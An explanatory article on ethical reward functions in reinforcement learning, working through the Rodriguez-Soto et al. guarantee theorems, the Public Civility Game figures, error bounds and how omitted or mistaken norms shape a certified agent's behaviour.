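# Guarantees of ethical behaviour and errors in hand-specified ethical rewards

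## How ethical rewards are written for learning agents

An ethical reward is a set of numbers that a learning agent's designers assign to its situations and acts to state how ethical each act is. Research on such rewards belongs to machine ethics, the study of how machines behave towards people and other machines, and to value alignment, the effort to keep that behaviour in line with human values. Few of these studies contain mathematical proofs. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a systematic review, lists six that do. The best developed proofs come from a group in Barcelona. Its paper *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under stated conditions, the best behaviour available to an agent will be ethical. "Ethical" is a technical term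 here, and its meaning depends on what the designers wrote down.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a robot, a game-playing program, a simulated car) learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward; a negative reward is a penalty. Over many attempts, the agent moves towards the behaviour that brings the most reward. Designers choose the reward instead of programming the behaviour directly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls the resulting systems very powerful optimisers and sees a danger if they optimise something people did not really want.

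The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions that the agent can take;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state;
- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its face value.

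"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The reward also depends only on these. If a promise made yesterday ought to matter today, the designers have to record it in the description of the state.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it brings in on average. In the notation of *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), slightly expanded, the value of a policy π is

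J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. A value function gives the same quantity for each possible starting state. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure. In small problems a standard algorithm, Q-learning, can find one by keeping a table of estimates, one for each action in each state, and correcting them as rewards come in. In large problems a neural network takes the place of the table, and such networks, Vishwanath and colleagues note, often fail to reach an optimum.

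Optimal policies often include acts with negative rewards. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish two senses in which an act can be good for an agent: locally, when its own reward is positive, and globally, when it belongs to the optimal policy. An agent that loses one point per step will still walk ten steps to gain twenty points. Likewise, an agent will perform an act that carries a moral penalty if the act leads to a reward that outweighs the penalty.

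### A second reward

An agent's individual reward is the reward for its own task, without ethical considerations. If a robot has to buy an object and its reward depends only on how quickly and cheaply it brings the object back, its best strategy may be to steal it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take this example from earlier work to illustrate a moral norm that has to hold without exception. Designers can change the reward so that stealing is no longer the best strategy. Changing the reward is the most common approach in the field. The tables of Vishwanath and colleagues list 22 works that change the reward function and eight that change the policy.

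Knoks and Slavkovik argue against mixing moral penalties into the task reward from the start. In their view, morality and self-interest are separate domains with separate standards, and what is best by one can be wrong by the other, so an agent's moral standard needs its own reward function. Their example is a system by Noothigattu and colleagues that taught the video-game character Pac-Man not to eat ghosts. One of its two policies came from a reward that combined game points with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the system has no purely moral reward, and so no principled basis for calling any of its policies moral.

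A multi-objective MDP has the same states, actions and transitions as an ordinary one, but several reward functions, so each policy has a list of values instead of a single value. There may then be no policy that is best on every reward. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Often neither of two policies dominates, for example when one scores higher on speed and the other on kindness. Someone then has to decide how much speed to give up for more kindness.

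Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues split the work into two steps. In the first, reward specification, the designers turn their ethical knowledge into a reward function alongside the individual reward. In the second, ethical embedding, an algorithm multiplies the ethical reward by an ethical weight and adds the result to the individual reward. The weight is set high enough that the ethical reward takes priority wherever the two conflict. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP with one reward, so it can learn with a simple method such as Q-learning. The second step addresses a known weakness of some other methods, which, according to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), do not guarantee that an agent will respect moral principles when breaking them brings a much larger reward. The same work observes that several approaches do not make clear how the moral values they use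 were obtained, which is a question about the first step.

### From a moral value to numbers

For the first step, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues start from moral philosophy. They say that traditional theories sorted acts into the obligatory, the prohibited and the permitted. In the twentieth century, philosophers such as J. O. Urmson and Roderick Chisholm drew attention to a fourth class, "supererogatory" acts, which are good to do but not required by duty. The usual example is charity. Because a list of duties leaves out such acts, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues conclude that a moral value must have two sides: a normative side, for what one must or must not do, and an evaluative side, for how praiseworthy or blameworthy an act is. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a similar division in recent philosophy, in which right and wrong are all-or-nothing, with no act falling between them, while good and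 bad come in degrees around a neutral point.

Formally, a moral value is a pair:

- a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges a certain action;
- an evaluation function, which gives an action a number from −1 (it strongly demotes the value) to 1 (it strongly promotes it).

The norms and the evaluations must agree, so a prohibited action must have an evaluation below zero and an obligatory action an evaluation of zero or more. The norms also must not contradict one another, which excludes true moral dilemmas. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defend this exclusion with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

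The norms yield the normative component of the ethical reward. Take a norm about some action k. It produces a penalty of −1 in either of two cases:

- the norm prohibits k, and the agent does k;
- the norm obliges k, k is available in the current state, and the agent does something else.

In every other case the penalty is 0. The normative component for a state and an action is the sum of the penalties from all the norms:

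Rₙ(s, a) = sum of the penalties for doing a in s

The evaluation function E yields the evaluative component, a bonus for praiseworthy acts. For any action available in the state it is

Rₑ(s, a) = max(0, E(a))

and the ethical reward is simply

Rₙ(s, a) + Rₑ(s, a).

These formulas encode several moral decisions. Violating any norm subtracts exactly one point. An act that is bad but not prohibited has a negative evaluation, which the maximum turns into zero, so it gets the same reward as a neutral act. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose this to avoid restricting the agent further. Permissions never produce a penalty, so they do not affect the reward. The agent loses a point at every step where it could fulfil an obligation and does not.

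Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the two components equal weight in the sum because they read the ethical literature as giving them equal importance. Not all philosophers would accept adding them. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that moral reasons come in different kinds, such as a promise or a harm, and that one would expect them to be more than numbers that can always be added up. They are more favourable to later work in which each value has its own reward. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), an autonomous vehicle learns to act on safety, comfort and "achievement" (its individual objective), and its behaviour changes with the order in which the designers rank them.

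Designers need to evaluate only the acts they consider praiseworthy, since every other act gets a bonus of zero by default. Context is harder to handle. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues stress that the same act can be innocent in one setting and blameworthy in another, yet their evaluation function takes only the action as its input. Designers account for the setting through the list of actions available in each state and through how finely they distinguish actions. For example, "throwing garbage" is too coarse if it matters where the garbage lands.

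### The Public Civility Game

That example comes from the Public Civility Game, a small simulated world in which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues test their method. Two agents travel each day from their starting points to their destinations, say from home to work. The agent on the left, which is the learner, finds garbage blocking its way. It can quickly throw the garbage aside, but this hurts the other agent if the garbage lands where that agent is. It can also take the garbage to a bin, which is slower but safe for everyone. The agent on the right does not learn. It mostly walks straight ahead, except that at the beginning it has a 50% chance of standing still.

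The value to instil is civility, which has one norm prohibiting hitting the other agent with garbage. The learner's ethical reward comes from the evaluation function, which gives 1 for using the bin and −1 for hitting the other agent. Throwing the garbage aside without hitting anybody is permitted and has an ethical reward of 0. The individual reward is 20 at the destination and −1 everywhere else, which favours speed. The discount factor is 0.7.

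Three policies matter in this game, because each of them is optimal for some ethical weight and no other policy is. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which restates the method, lists a policy's individual, normative and evaluative values separately, and the figures published for the game are easiest to read in that form:

| Policy | What the learner does | Individual value | Normative value | Evaluative value |
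|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | Clears the way without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Regimented | Never hits the other agent, but does not always use the bin | 1.43 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Ethical | Always takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 0.24 |

These values are averages of discounted totals, so they look small beside the rewards of 20 and 1. An agent that spends three steps on the road at −1 each and then collects its 20 points has a total of −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20, or 4.67, which is the individual value of the Unethical policy. With five steps on the road, the total is 0.59, the value of the Ethical policy. The Regimented policy's value, 1.43, is the average of a four-step and a five-step journey. The evaluative values are discounted in the same way. A bonus of 1 that arrives after four steps is worth 0.7⁴, or 0.24, and the Regimented policy's 0.12 is half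 of that. This policy therefore seems to use the bin on about half of its journeys and throw the garbage aside on the rest, presumably when nobody is in the way.

Acting civilly lowers the agent's individual value here by about four points, and most of that loss comes from no longer hitting people. Moving from the Regimented policy to the Ethical one lowers it by another 0.84 and adds 0.12 of praise. If only the individual reward counted, the Unethical policy would be the best by a wide margin.

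Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical if it never violates a listed norm and collects the most evaluative reward possible. The Regimented policy violates no listed norm but collects less than the maximum evaluative reward, so it is not ethical by this definition, although many people would find nothing wrong with it. An ethical-optimal policy collects the most individual reward of any ethical policy. In this game, an agent following such a policy goes by way of the bin and otherwise wastes no time.

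It is a very small world, with one norm and one praiseworthy act, and Vishwanath and colleagues found it only in papers by this one team. They also found that few research groups share test cases, which makes it difficult to compare methods. But the small size makes it easier to trace how an error in an ethical reward affects behaviour, because one can check every figure.

### Which values, and how to encode them

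Gabriel divides the problem of value alignment into two parts. The normative part is to decide which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode in artificial agents. The technical part is to encode them so that the agents reliably do what they ought to do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adopt this division and state that their paper deals with the technical part. They show how to produce an agent that acts on a given moral value, but leave to others where the value comes from and whether it is a good one.

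The division is not entirely clean. Gabriel himself doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like later. An agent that maximises a total fits naturally with utilitarianism, which does the same, but less well with rights, which are supposed to hold even when violating them would raise the total. The choice of method can thus favour some moral views over others before anyone has discussed them. The formulas above do this by assigning an equal penalty to every violation and zero to every permitted wrong. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues partly acknowledge the overlap, since elsewhere in the same paper they present their definition of a moral value as an approach to the ethical challenge too.

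McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and came to a similar view. They write that separating the two parts makes it easier to limit a paper's scope but hides how the parts affect each other, and that the normative part gets much less attention. They also found that the goals people state often leave out important parts of what they want, a recurring difficulty that directly concerns ethical rewards. Vishwanath and colleagues add that most of the methods they reviewed do not specify who decided what counts as right or wrong.

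Knoks and Slavkovik describe a neighbouring field, the study of norms in multi-agent systems, where researchers typically stipulate that a given set of norms is moral and then call an agent's behaviour moral insofar as it complies. This criterion is clear, but it rules out by definition any mistake in the norms themselves, even though rules can be mistaken.

A written reward is mistaken if it departs from the intended standard, which is what the designers, or the people they answer to, would count as ethical on full reflection. Gabriel's survey of possible targets for alignment shows why reflection matters. An agent might follow people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, or their values. Following instructions can be too literal, and Gabriel notes that even intentions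 can be misinformed or unethical. The intended standard is closest to people's values, but like the rational and informed preferences, it assumes good information and clear thinking. People will disagree about what the standard contains, and Gabriel thinks the harder problem is to find principles they can accept as fair despite that disagreement. But people can disagree about a great deal and still recognise that a particular reward is wrong.

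A written reward can differ from people's ethical standard without doing damage. Suppose that the people who live on the street in the Public Civility Game think it wrong to leave garbage lying about, even where it hits nobody. The written reward for that act is zero, but this does not matter in the game as it stands, because the ethical policy takes the garbage to the bin anyway. If the street had no bin, throwing the garbage aside and standing still in front of it would have the same ethical reward, zero, and the individual reward would be higher for throwing. A difference is a misspecification if it can change which policy is best, as this one does once the bin is gone.

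## What the proofs establish and how an error passes through them

In 2022 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved two theorems about the ethical reward. The specification theorem covers an agent that maximises only the ethical reward, and the embedding theorem covers an agent that also has a task. Both theorems hold only if an ethical policy exists.

### The existence condition

The existence condition is the assumption that at least one ethical policy is available in the modelled environment. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues connect it to the ethical principle "ought implies can", which means nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

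The condition is strong because an ethical policy has to collect as much evaluative reward as any policy could, including policies that break norms. Take a robot with a norm against stealing and a bonus for each gift to charity. If it could give more by stealing first, it could earn the highest evaluative total only by violating the norm, so no policy would count as ethical and the theorems would not apply. They also do not apply where some violation is unavoidable, because the 2022 definition requires a normative value of exactly zero. An earlier definition, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021), was more lenient and required only the best normative value that any policy can reach.

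The 2021 paper also justifies splitting the ethical reward into two components as a way to stop an agent from accumulating praiseworthy acts while disregarding norms. But the algorithm adds the two components together, so the split by itself does not prevent this. If a robot commits one theft to make two gifts, its total is −1 + 2 = 1, ignoring discounting, while an honest robot with nothing to give has a total of 0. The existence condition excludes such cases.

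In a small model, designers can check the condition by separately computing the best normative value, the best evaluative value and the best sum of the two. The condition holds if the best normative value is zero and the best sum equals the best evaluative value. The published algorithm does not include this check.

### The two theorems

If the existence condition holds, every policy that is optimal for the ethical reward is an ethical policy. This is the specification theorem, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call "specification soundness".

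Each policy has a normative value Vₙ and an evaluative value Vₑ. The sum Vₙ + Vₑ cannot exceed the highest possible Vₙ plus the highest possible Vₑ. An ethical policy reaches both maxima, so it attains this upper bound. Any other policy that attains it must also reach both maxima, because if one value fell short, the other would have to exceed its maximum. So every policy with the highest sum is ethical.

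The embedding theorem ("algorithm completeness") adds the task. Take any moral value and any finite MDP that satisfies the existence condition. The algorithm then produces an MDP with the single reward

R₀ + w (Rₙ + Rₑ)

in which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal. Here R₀ is the individual reward and w is the ethical weight.

To see why a suitable weight always exists, compare the ethical-optimal policy with an unethical policy that does better on the task. At w = 0 the unethical policy wins. But it has the lower ethical value, so every increase in w helps the ethical-optimal policy more, and from some point on the ethical-optimal policy wins for good. The two policies tie at

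w = individual value given up / ethical value gained

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, which choose one action in each state. So there is a largest tie point, and at any weight above it no unethical policy is optimal. The ethical policies all have the same ethical value, so the optimal ones are those with the highest individual reward, which makes them ethical-optimal.

The algorithm computes the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of positive weights. From this set it takes the policies with the highest and second-highest ethical values and solves for the weight at which they tie. It does not have to compare every pair of policies, because the 2021 paper proves that the second-highest is the only one that has to be compared with the highest.

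### The weight in the Public Civility Game

The convex hull of the civility game consists of the Unethical, Regimented and Ethical policies. The Ethical policy has the highest ethical value, and the Regimented policy is the runner-up. They tie at

w = (1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 0.84 / 0.12 = 7

The Unethical policy drops out earlier, at about 5.2. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add a small margin and use 7.1.

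Comparing two choices for an agent one step from its destination explains the number 7. The agent can arrive at once and collect 20 points, or it can spend that step on the bin and get −1 now and 0.7 × 20 = 14 on the next step, a total of 13. The detour loses seven points and earns one point of praise, so praise needs a weight of at least 7.

In the passage on training, the 2022 paper has different figures: a weight of 0.71 and a final ethical value of 2.4. These conflict with its own table and appear to be misprints. In the 2021 version of the game, the ethical bonus and the penalty were 10 points instead of 1. That version does give a weight just above 0.7 and an ethical value of 2.4, so the figures probably carried over from there. The difference matters, as the combined totals show when the ethical rewards are 1 and −1:

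| Ethical weight | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 4.315 | 1.515 | 0.760 |
| 6 | 1.670 | 2.150 | 2.030 |
| 7.1 | 1.120 | 2.282 | 2.294 |

With a weight of 0.71, the agent would learn to throw garbage without regard for the other agent.

The two versions of the game also show that an error in the overall scale of the ethical rewards is harmless. If designers make every ethical reward ten times too large, the algorithm returns a weight ten times smaller, and the agent behaves as before. Only the relative sizes of the ethical rewards affect which policy is best.

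### Several values in order of rank

People usually have more than one moral value. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to a "value system", a set of values in strict order of priority, each with its own reward. Achievement, the agent's own task, may never come first.

The order works like the alphabetical order of words, hence the technical name "lexicographic". A policy that does better on the top value wins, whatever happens to the others. The next value matters only if there is a tie on the top one, and so on down the list. The paper has a small example with one situation and four possible actions. The weights in this version are 4 for the top value, 3 for the middle and 1 for the bottom:

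| Action | Top value | Middle value | Bottom value | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −1 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| a₂ | 8 | 1 | −2 | 33 |
| a₃ | 8 | 4 | 3 | 47 |
| a₄ | 2 | 5 | 3 | 26 |

Actions a₂ and a₃ tie on the top value, and a₃ does better on the middle one. a₃ also has the highest weighted total, so an agent with a single reward will choose correctly.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such weights exist for every finite model and every ranking. For two values, they use the argument above. They divide the loss on the lower value by the gain on the higher, take the largest ratio, and add a little. For more values, they first merge all the values below the top one into a single weighted reward, which leaves two rewards, and then apply the same step. They find the weights with linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a sum under constraints. The constraints require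 the ethical policy to score higher than every other policy on the convex hull.

This version does not need the existence condition because it defines an ethical policy as whichever policy ranks highest, and a finite model always has a highest-ranked policy. This definition is weaker. If every available policy harms somebody, the one that harms least according to the listed values still counts as ethical, and the theorem's guarantee covers it.

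*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that there is in general no straightforward way to turn a strict ranking into a single reward. It proposes a family of algorithms that instead take several rewards and maximise them in order. This is compatible with the result that suitable weights exist for each finite model, because designers still have to compute the weights for that model, and a different model may need different ones.

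The computation can take hours. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrated the method with a simulated car, for which the program returned weights of 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. They then measured running times on artificial grid worlds with two to nine values. With seven values and 823,543 states, the algorithm took about 4.8 hours, nearly all of it spent on the convex hull. Most of the settings with more than seven values took over ten hours. If people change the ranking of their values, the designers can keep the convex hull and repeat only the last two steps, which took a fraction of a second. But they have to compute the hull again if they find a mistake in one of the rewards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the journal version, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026, as combining multi-objective learning with linear programming in the same way.

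### What the theorems assume

For the theorems to tell anyone how a real agent will behave, four things have to be true:

- The norms and evaluations are correct.
- The environment is finite, and the designers know its states, actions and transition probabilities.
- An ethical policy exists, at least in the single-value case.
- The agent's learning method finds an optimal policy.

The algorithm needs a known model because it must evaluate policies, using the transition probabilities, before it can set the weight. This need is easy to overlook because the agent itself can learn by trial and error with Q-learning, which requires no model. If the transition probabilities are wrong, the weight may be too small.

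*Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, describes the earlier method as limited to small-scale problems and extends it with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) likewise replaces the exact embedding with an approximate one, for environments where several agents learn at once. The exact theorem does not automatically cover an approximate weight or a neural network that may not reach the optimum.

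The assumption about learning also limits the theorem's guarantee to the policy at the end of learning, so the theorem puts no limit on violations during training. In the civility game, the agent trained for 5,000 rounds, and its values settled within the first 1,500. Until then, it was learning by trial and error and could throw garbage at its neighbour and take the penalty.

Unlike the other assumptions, the correctness of the norms and evaluations is not a formal condition of either theorem. It comes in through the word "ethical", which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define "with respect to" a given moral value and use as a synonym for "value-aligned". They informally describe values as facts about what is good or bad, and as more than preferences, but the mathematics does not use that description. The embedding theorem holds for any moral value that fits the definition, much as a proof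 about a computer program shows that the program meets its specification, whatever the specification is. In the 2021 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explicitly assume that somebody has already supplied the reward specification.

To test how much "any" covers, we can invert civility. Suppose the norm prohibits using the bin, and the evaluation function gives −1 for using the bin and 1 for hitting the other agent. This meets the formal definition of a moral value, because its one norm does not contradict itself and the prohibited act has a negative evaluation. An ethical policy exists, since an agent can avoid the bin and hit the other agent as often and as early as possible. The algorithm will therefore find a weight that makes this the best behaviour, and the agent will be provably value-aligned.

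### How the certified policy inherits an error

Nobody would write that reward by accident. The argument about ordinary mistakes has the same structure, though, and it is worth setting out in steps:

1. In the environment that the algorithm builds, every optimal policy is ethical-optimal according to the written reward.
2. The agent learns an optimal policy.
3. The written reward is misspecified, and in this environment no policy that is ethical-optimal by the written reward is also best by the intended standard.
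4. Nothing that happens between writing the reward and finishing the training brings in further information about the intended standard.
5. So the agent learns a policy that is wrong by the intended standard, and the proof applies to this policy exactly as it would to a correct one.

Step 1 comes from the embedding theorem, and step 2 is one of the theorem's practical assumptions, so anyone who relies on the guarantee has accepted both. Step 3 depends on the particular reward and environment, and it can be false even when the reward contains a mistake. If step 3 is true, the agent's policy is wrong and, by step 4, the procedure will give no warning.

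Step 4 has exceptions. If a designer prohibits an act but mistypes its evaluation as positive, the reward breaks the rule that norms and evaluations must agree, and a program could check for that. A failure of the existence condition could also alert designers to two parts of the reward that conflict. But these checks only compare parts of the written reward with each other, so they would not detect a norm that everyone forgot to include. Designers would also be wise to watch the trained agent and object to any behaviour they think is wrong. Their confidence would then come from watching the agent, which they could do without a theorem.

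The argument does not establish how wrong the policy is. A defender of the framework can accept all five steps and reply that every specification is slightly wrong, and that a slightly wrong reward should produce only slightly wrong behaviour.

### When small errors do little harm

This reply has a precise form. Suppose that the written ethical reward is never more than e away from the intended one, for any action in any state. Over a whole run, an error of at most e at each step adds up, with discounting, to at most

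e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

So the written reward can overrate or underrate any policy by e/(1 − γ) at most. In the worst case it overrates the policy that the agent learns by this amount and underrates the truly best policy by the same amount. The agent's loss of ethical value, by the intended standard, is therefore at most

2e / (1 − γ)

In the civility game γ is 0.7, so the loss is at most 6.7 times e, and an error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 0.067. With a discount factor of 0.99, which suits longer tasks, the multiplier is 200, so the errors have to be much smaller to keep the loss as small. The bound holds for the certified policy whatever the ethical weight is, because the theorem ensures that this policy maximises the written ethical reward.

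The bound is reassuring if the designers have roughly the right numbers everywhere. But e is the largest error anywhere, so a single bad entry can set it. If the designers leave out a norm, the error is 1 for the act it should have prohibited, which makes e = 1. The bound is then 2/(1 − γ). Ethical rewards between −1 and 1 already give values between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so no policy could lose more than that anyway, and the bound adds no guarantee.

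The bound also measures only ethical value. The individual reward does not appear in it at all.

### A tiny bonus at a very high price

Suppose the learner in the civility game can also wait in the street, and the written evaluation function gives waiting a bonus of 0.01, perhaps because someone meant to praise giving way to others. The intended standard gives waiting no bonus. Suppose also that the journey ends at the destination and the learner receives no reward after that.

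An ethical policy must now also collect the bonus for waiting. The best plan is to take the garbage straight to the bin, since the bonus of 1 for the bin is worth far more than a pause, and then stand in the street forever. An agent that continues to its destination gives up the later bonuses, so it is no longer ethical by the definition.

The algorithm has to find a weight that makes the standing agent's policy the best one. One step from the destination, a pause costs seven points of individual reward, as before, but this time it earns 0.01 instead of 1. The weight must therefore exceed

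7 / 0.01 = 700

and with such a weight the agent never arrives. Its individual value falls from 0.59 to −3.33, which is the value of losing a point at every step forever. If the mistaken bonus were 0.001, the weight would have to exceed 7,000 and the agent would do the same thing.

By the intended standard, no ethical value is lost here, because the garbage is in the bin and nobody has been hit. The bound of 0.067 is therefore correct, but the agent has abandoned its task for a bonus that should not exist. With the old weight of 7.1, a pause would have earned only 0.071 and lost seven, so the agent would have kept walking. The error changes the agent's behaviour because the procedure that secures the guarantee raises the weight until even the smallest ethical reward outweighs the task.

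Designers can treat a very large weight as a warning, since it means the agent is giving up a lot of individual value for a little ethical value. But they cannot identify an error from the weight alone, because an intentionally small bonus would produce the same weight.

With several ranked values, an error can also make the agent sacrifice ethical values. In the example with four actions, suppose the designers overrate a₂ by 0.01 on the top value, so that it scores 8.01 instead of 8. Now a₂ beats a₃ on the top value, and the lower values are not compared. The agent gives up three points on the middle value and five on the bottom one because of a 0.01 error. The middle value may be something people care about a great deal, such as honesty or comfort in illness. If the bottom value is achievement, with its weight fixed at 1, the weight of the top value must rise from 4 to more than 500. The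 higher a value ranks, the more accurate its reward has to be, because a small error in it can override every value below.

### Rare errors under strong optimisation

An error can also be large and rare. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues give a more general result about such errors in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (August 2026). They model a world with a set of possible states, and people assign each state a value between 0 (the worst imaginable) and 1 (the best). An agent has its own values for the same states, and its developers have ensured that the two sets of values agree on all but a small fraction of states. The agent then starts to optimise the world.

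Their model represents optimising power as a number k. At k = 0, the states keep their original probabilities. As k grows, the average value that the agent assigns to the world never falls, and as k goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on the states that the agent rates highest. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if, in this limit, the average human value of the world falls to its lowest possible level for every starting point and every method of optimisation that fits the definition.

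For a finite world they ask how small the fraction of disagreement must be to rule out catastrophic values, and prove two theorems:

- If people regard no state as perfect, and do not value all states equally, catastrophic values are possible as soon as the developers tolerate an error in a single state.
- If people do regard some states as perfect, and their values take at least three different levels, catastrophic values are possible as soon as the tolerated number of wrong states is one more than the number of perfect states.

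The proofs assign the agent's top rating of 1 to the state that people value least. If no other state has a rating of 1, a strong enough optimiser will end up there. If perfect states exist, the agent must also wrongly rate each of them below 1, since otherwise the optimiser could end up in one of them instead.

Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Each train can go straight or turn, and they crash if both turn.

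| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three states out of four and causes a crash. If people rated the first state at 1.0, the agent would have to be wrong about that state too, or two out of four, to cause the crash. Each additional switch doubles the number of states. With ten switches there are 1,024 states, so an agent could agree with people on 99.9% of them and still choose the worst one.

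None of this contradicts the bound on small errors. The bound depends on the size of the largest error, while Cross and colleagues count how many states are wrong, and in the railway example the largest error is as big as it can be. Which measure is more relevant depends on how the reward was made. When designers write the reward by hand, with a whole point for each violation, a mistake is often a whole point in a few states, and the bound does not help with mistakes of that kind.

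Two further models in the same paper support a similar conclusion. In the first, the world is continuous, and the agent's values may differ from people's slightly everywhere and greatly in a small region. Catastrophic values are possible however small that region is, because the agent's values can have an arbitrarily thin spike at the worst state. In the second, the agent cares about all the same things as people but trades them off at different rates. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some such agents will sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

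These results depend on unlimited optimising power. One example optimiser in the paper multiplies the probability of each state by eᵏᵛ, where v is the agent's value for the state and k sets the optimiser's strength, and then rescales. Applied to the railway table, with all four states equally likely at the start, it gives an average human value of 0.50 at k = 0, 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and less than 0.01 at k = 50. A weak optimiser with a badly wrong rating does little worse than chance. This offers little reassurance about ethical policies, because the guarantee already requires a learner that reaches the optimum. However, unlike the optimiser in the model, an agent in an MDP can reach only the states its actions lead to, and an error about a state it cannot reach will never affect what it does.

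Cross and colleagues also acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic values exist, and that they have no estimate of how likely training is to produce them. Their constructions put the error where it does the most damage. Suppose instead that the error falls on one of the four railway states at random and raises the agent's value for it to 1. The agent will then choose that state, and the human value of the result will be 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 or 0, with equal probability. The average is 0.5, which is not catastrophic but is no better than setting the switches by tossing coins. An agent without the error would achieve 0.9.

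## Omitted norms

The simplest mistake in an ethical reward is to leave something out. An omission is a misspecification in which part of the intended standard has no effect on the written reward. It can happen in three ways:

- Nobody lists a norm, because nobody thought of it or because everybody took it for granted.
- The designers consider an act bad but permit it, so it has the same reward as a neutral act.
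- The norm is about more than one moment, as with keeping a promise or repairing a past wrong, and a reward for single states and actions cannot express it.

### The zero default

A reward function must return a number for every action in every state, including actions nobody has thought about. In the formulas of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, an act gets zero if no norm covers it and nobody has rated it as praiseworthy. An act that the designers examined and found harmless also gets zero, so the agent cannot distinguish the two cases. When two policies have the same ethical value, the agent chooses the one with the higher individual reward. It will therefore break an unlisted norm whenever doing so helps with its task, even slightly, and doesn't lower its ethical value.

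An act that the designers rate as bad but do not prohibit also gets zero. The designers could easily include negative evaluations in the reward, but the ethical embedding would then turn mild criticism into a ban. If they rated littering at −0.4, for example, an agent that could avoid littering would do so however much its task suffered. The framework can therefore treat a bad but permitted act only as neutral or, in effect, as forbidden, although people place many acts in between, such as being curt with a neighbour or taking the last seat.

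### Three deletions in the Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not consider incomplete versions of civility, but their published values are enough to calculate the effects of some omissions. Two parts of civility affect the reward: the norm against hitting the other agent and the praise for using the bin. The table gives the ethical value of each policy when the designers forget one or both parts. The individual values stay at 4.67 for the Unethical policy, 1.43 for the Regimented one and 0.59 for the Ethical one.

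| What the designers forget | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical | Which policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | Ethical, at weights above 7 |
| The norm against hitting | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 | Ethical, but only at weights above 17 or more |
| The praise for the bin | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | Regimented beats Ethical at every weight |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unethical, at every weight |

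**Without the norm against hitting**, using the bin still has the highest ethical value. But the Unethical policy no longer has a penalty, so it takes a larger weight to beat it:

w = (4.67 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0) = 4.08 / 0.24 = 17

The required weight of 17 is a lower bound, because the published table contains only policies that are best at some weight under the complete reward. With the norm removed, other policies might matter, and one of them could raise the required weight above 17.

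If the designers run the algorithm on the shortened reward, it will find a large enough weight and the agent will avoid hitting its neighbour, but only because garbage in the bin cannot hit anybody. If the bin were missing, nothing in the reward would protect the neighbour. The designers might also delete the norm on purpose, reasoning that it is redundant because the Ethical policy never hits anyone, and keep the old weight of 7.1. The Unethical policy then scores 4.67 and the Ethical policy 2.29, because removing the norm raises the weight needed for the Ethical policy to score higher.

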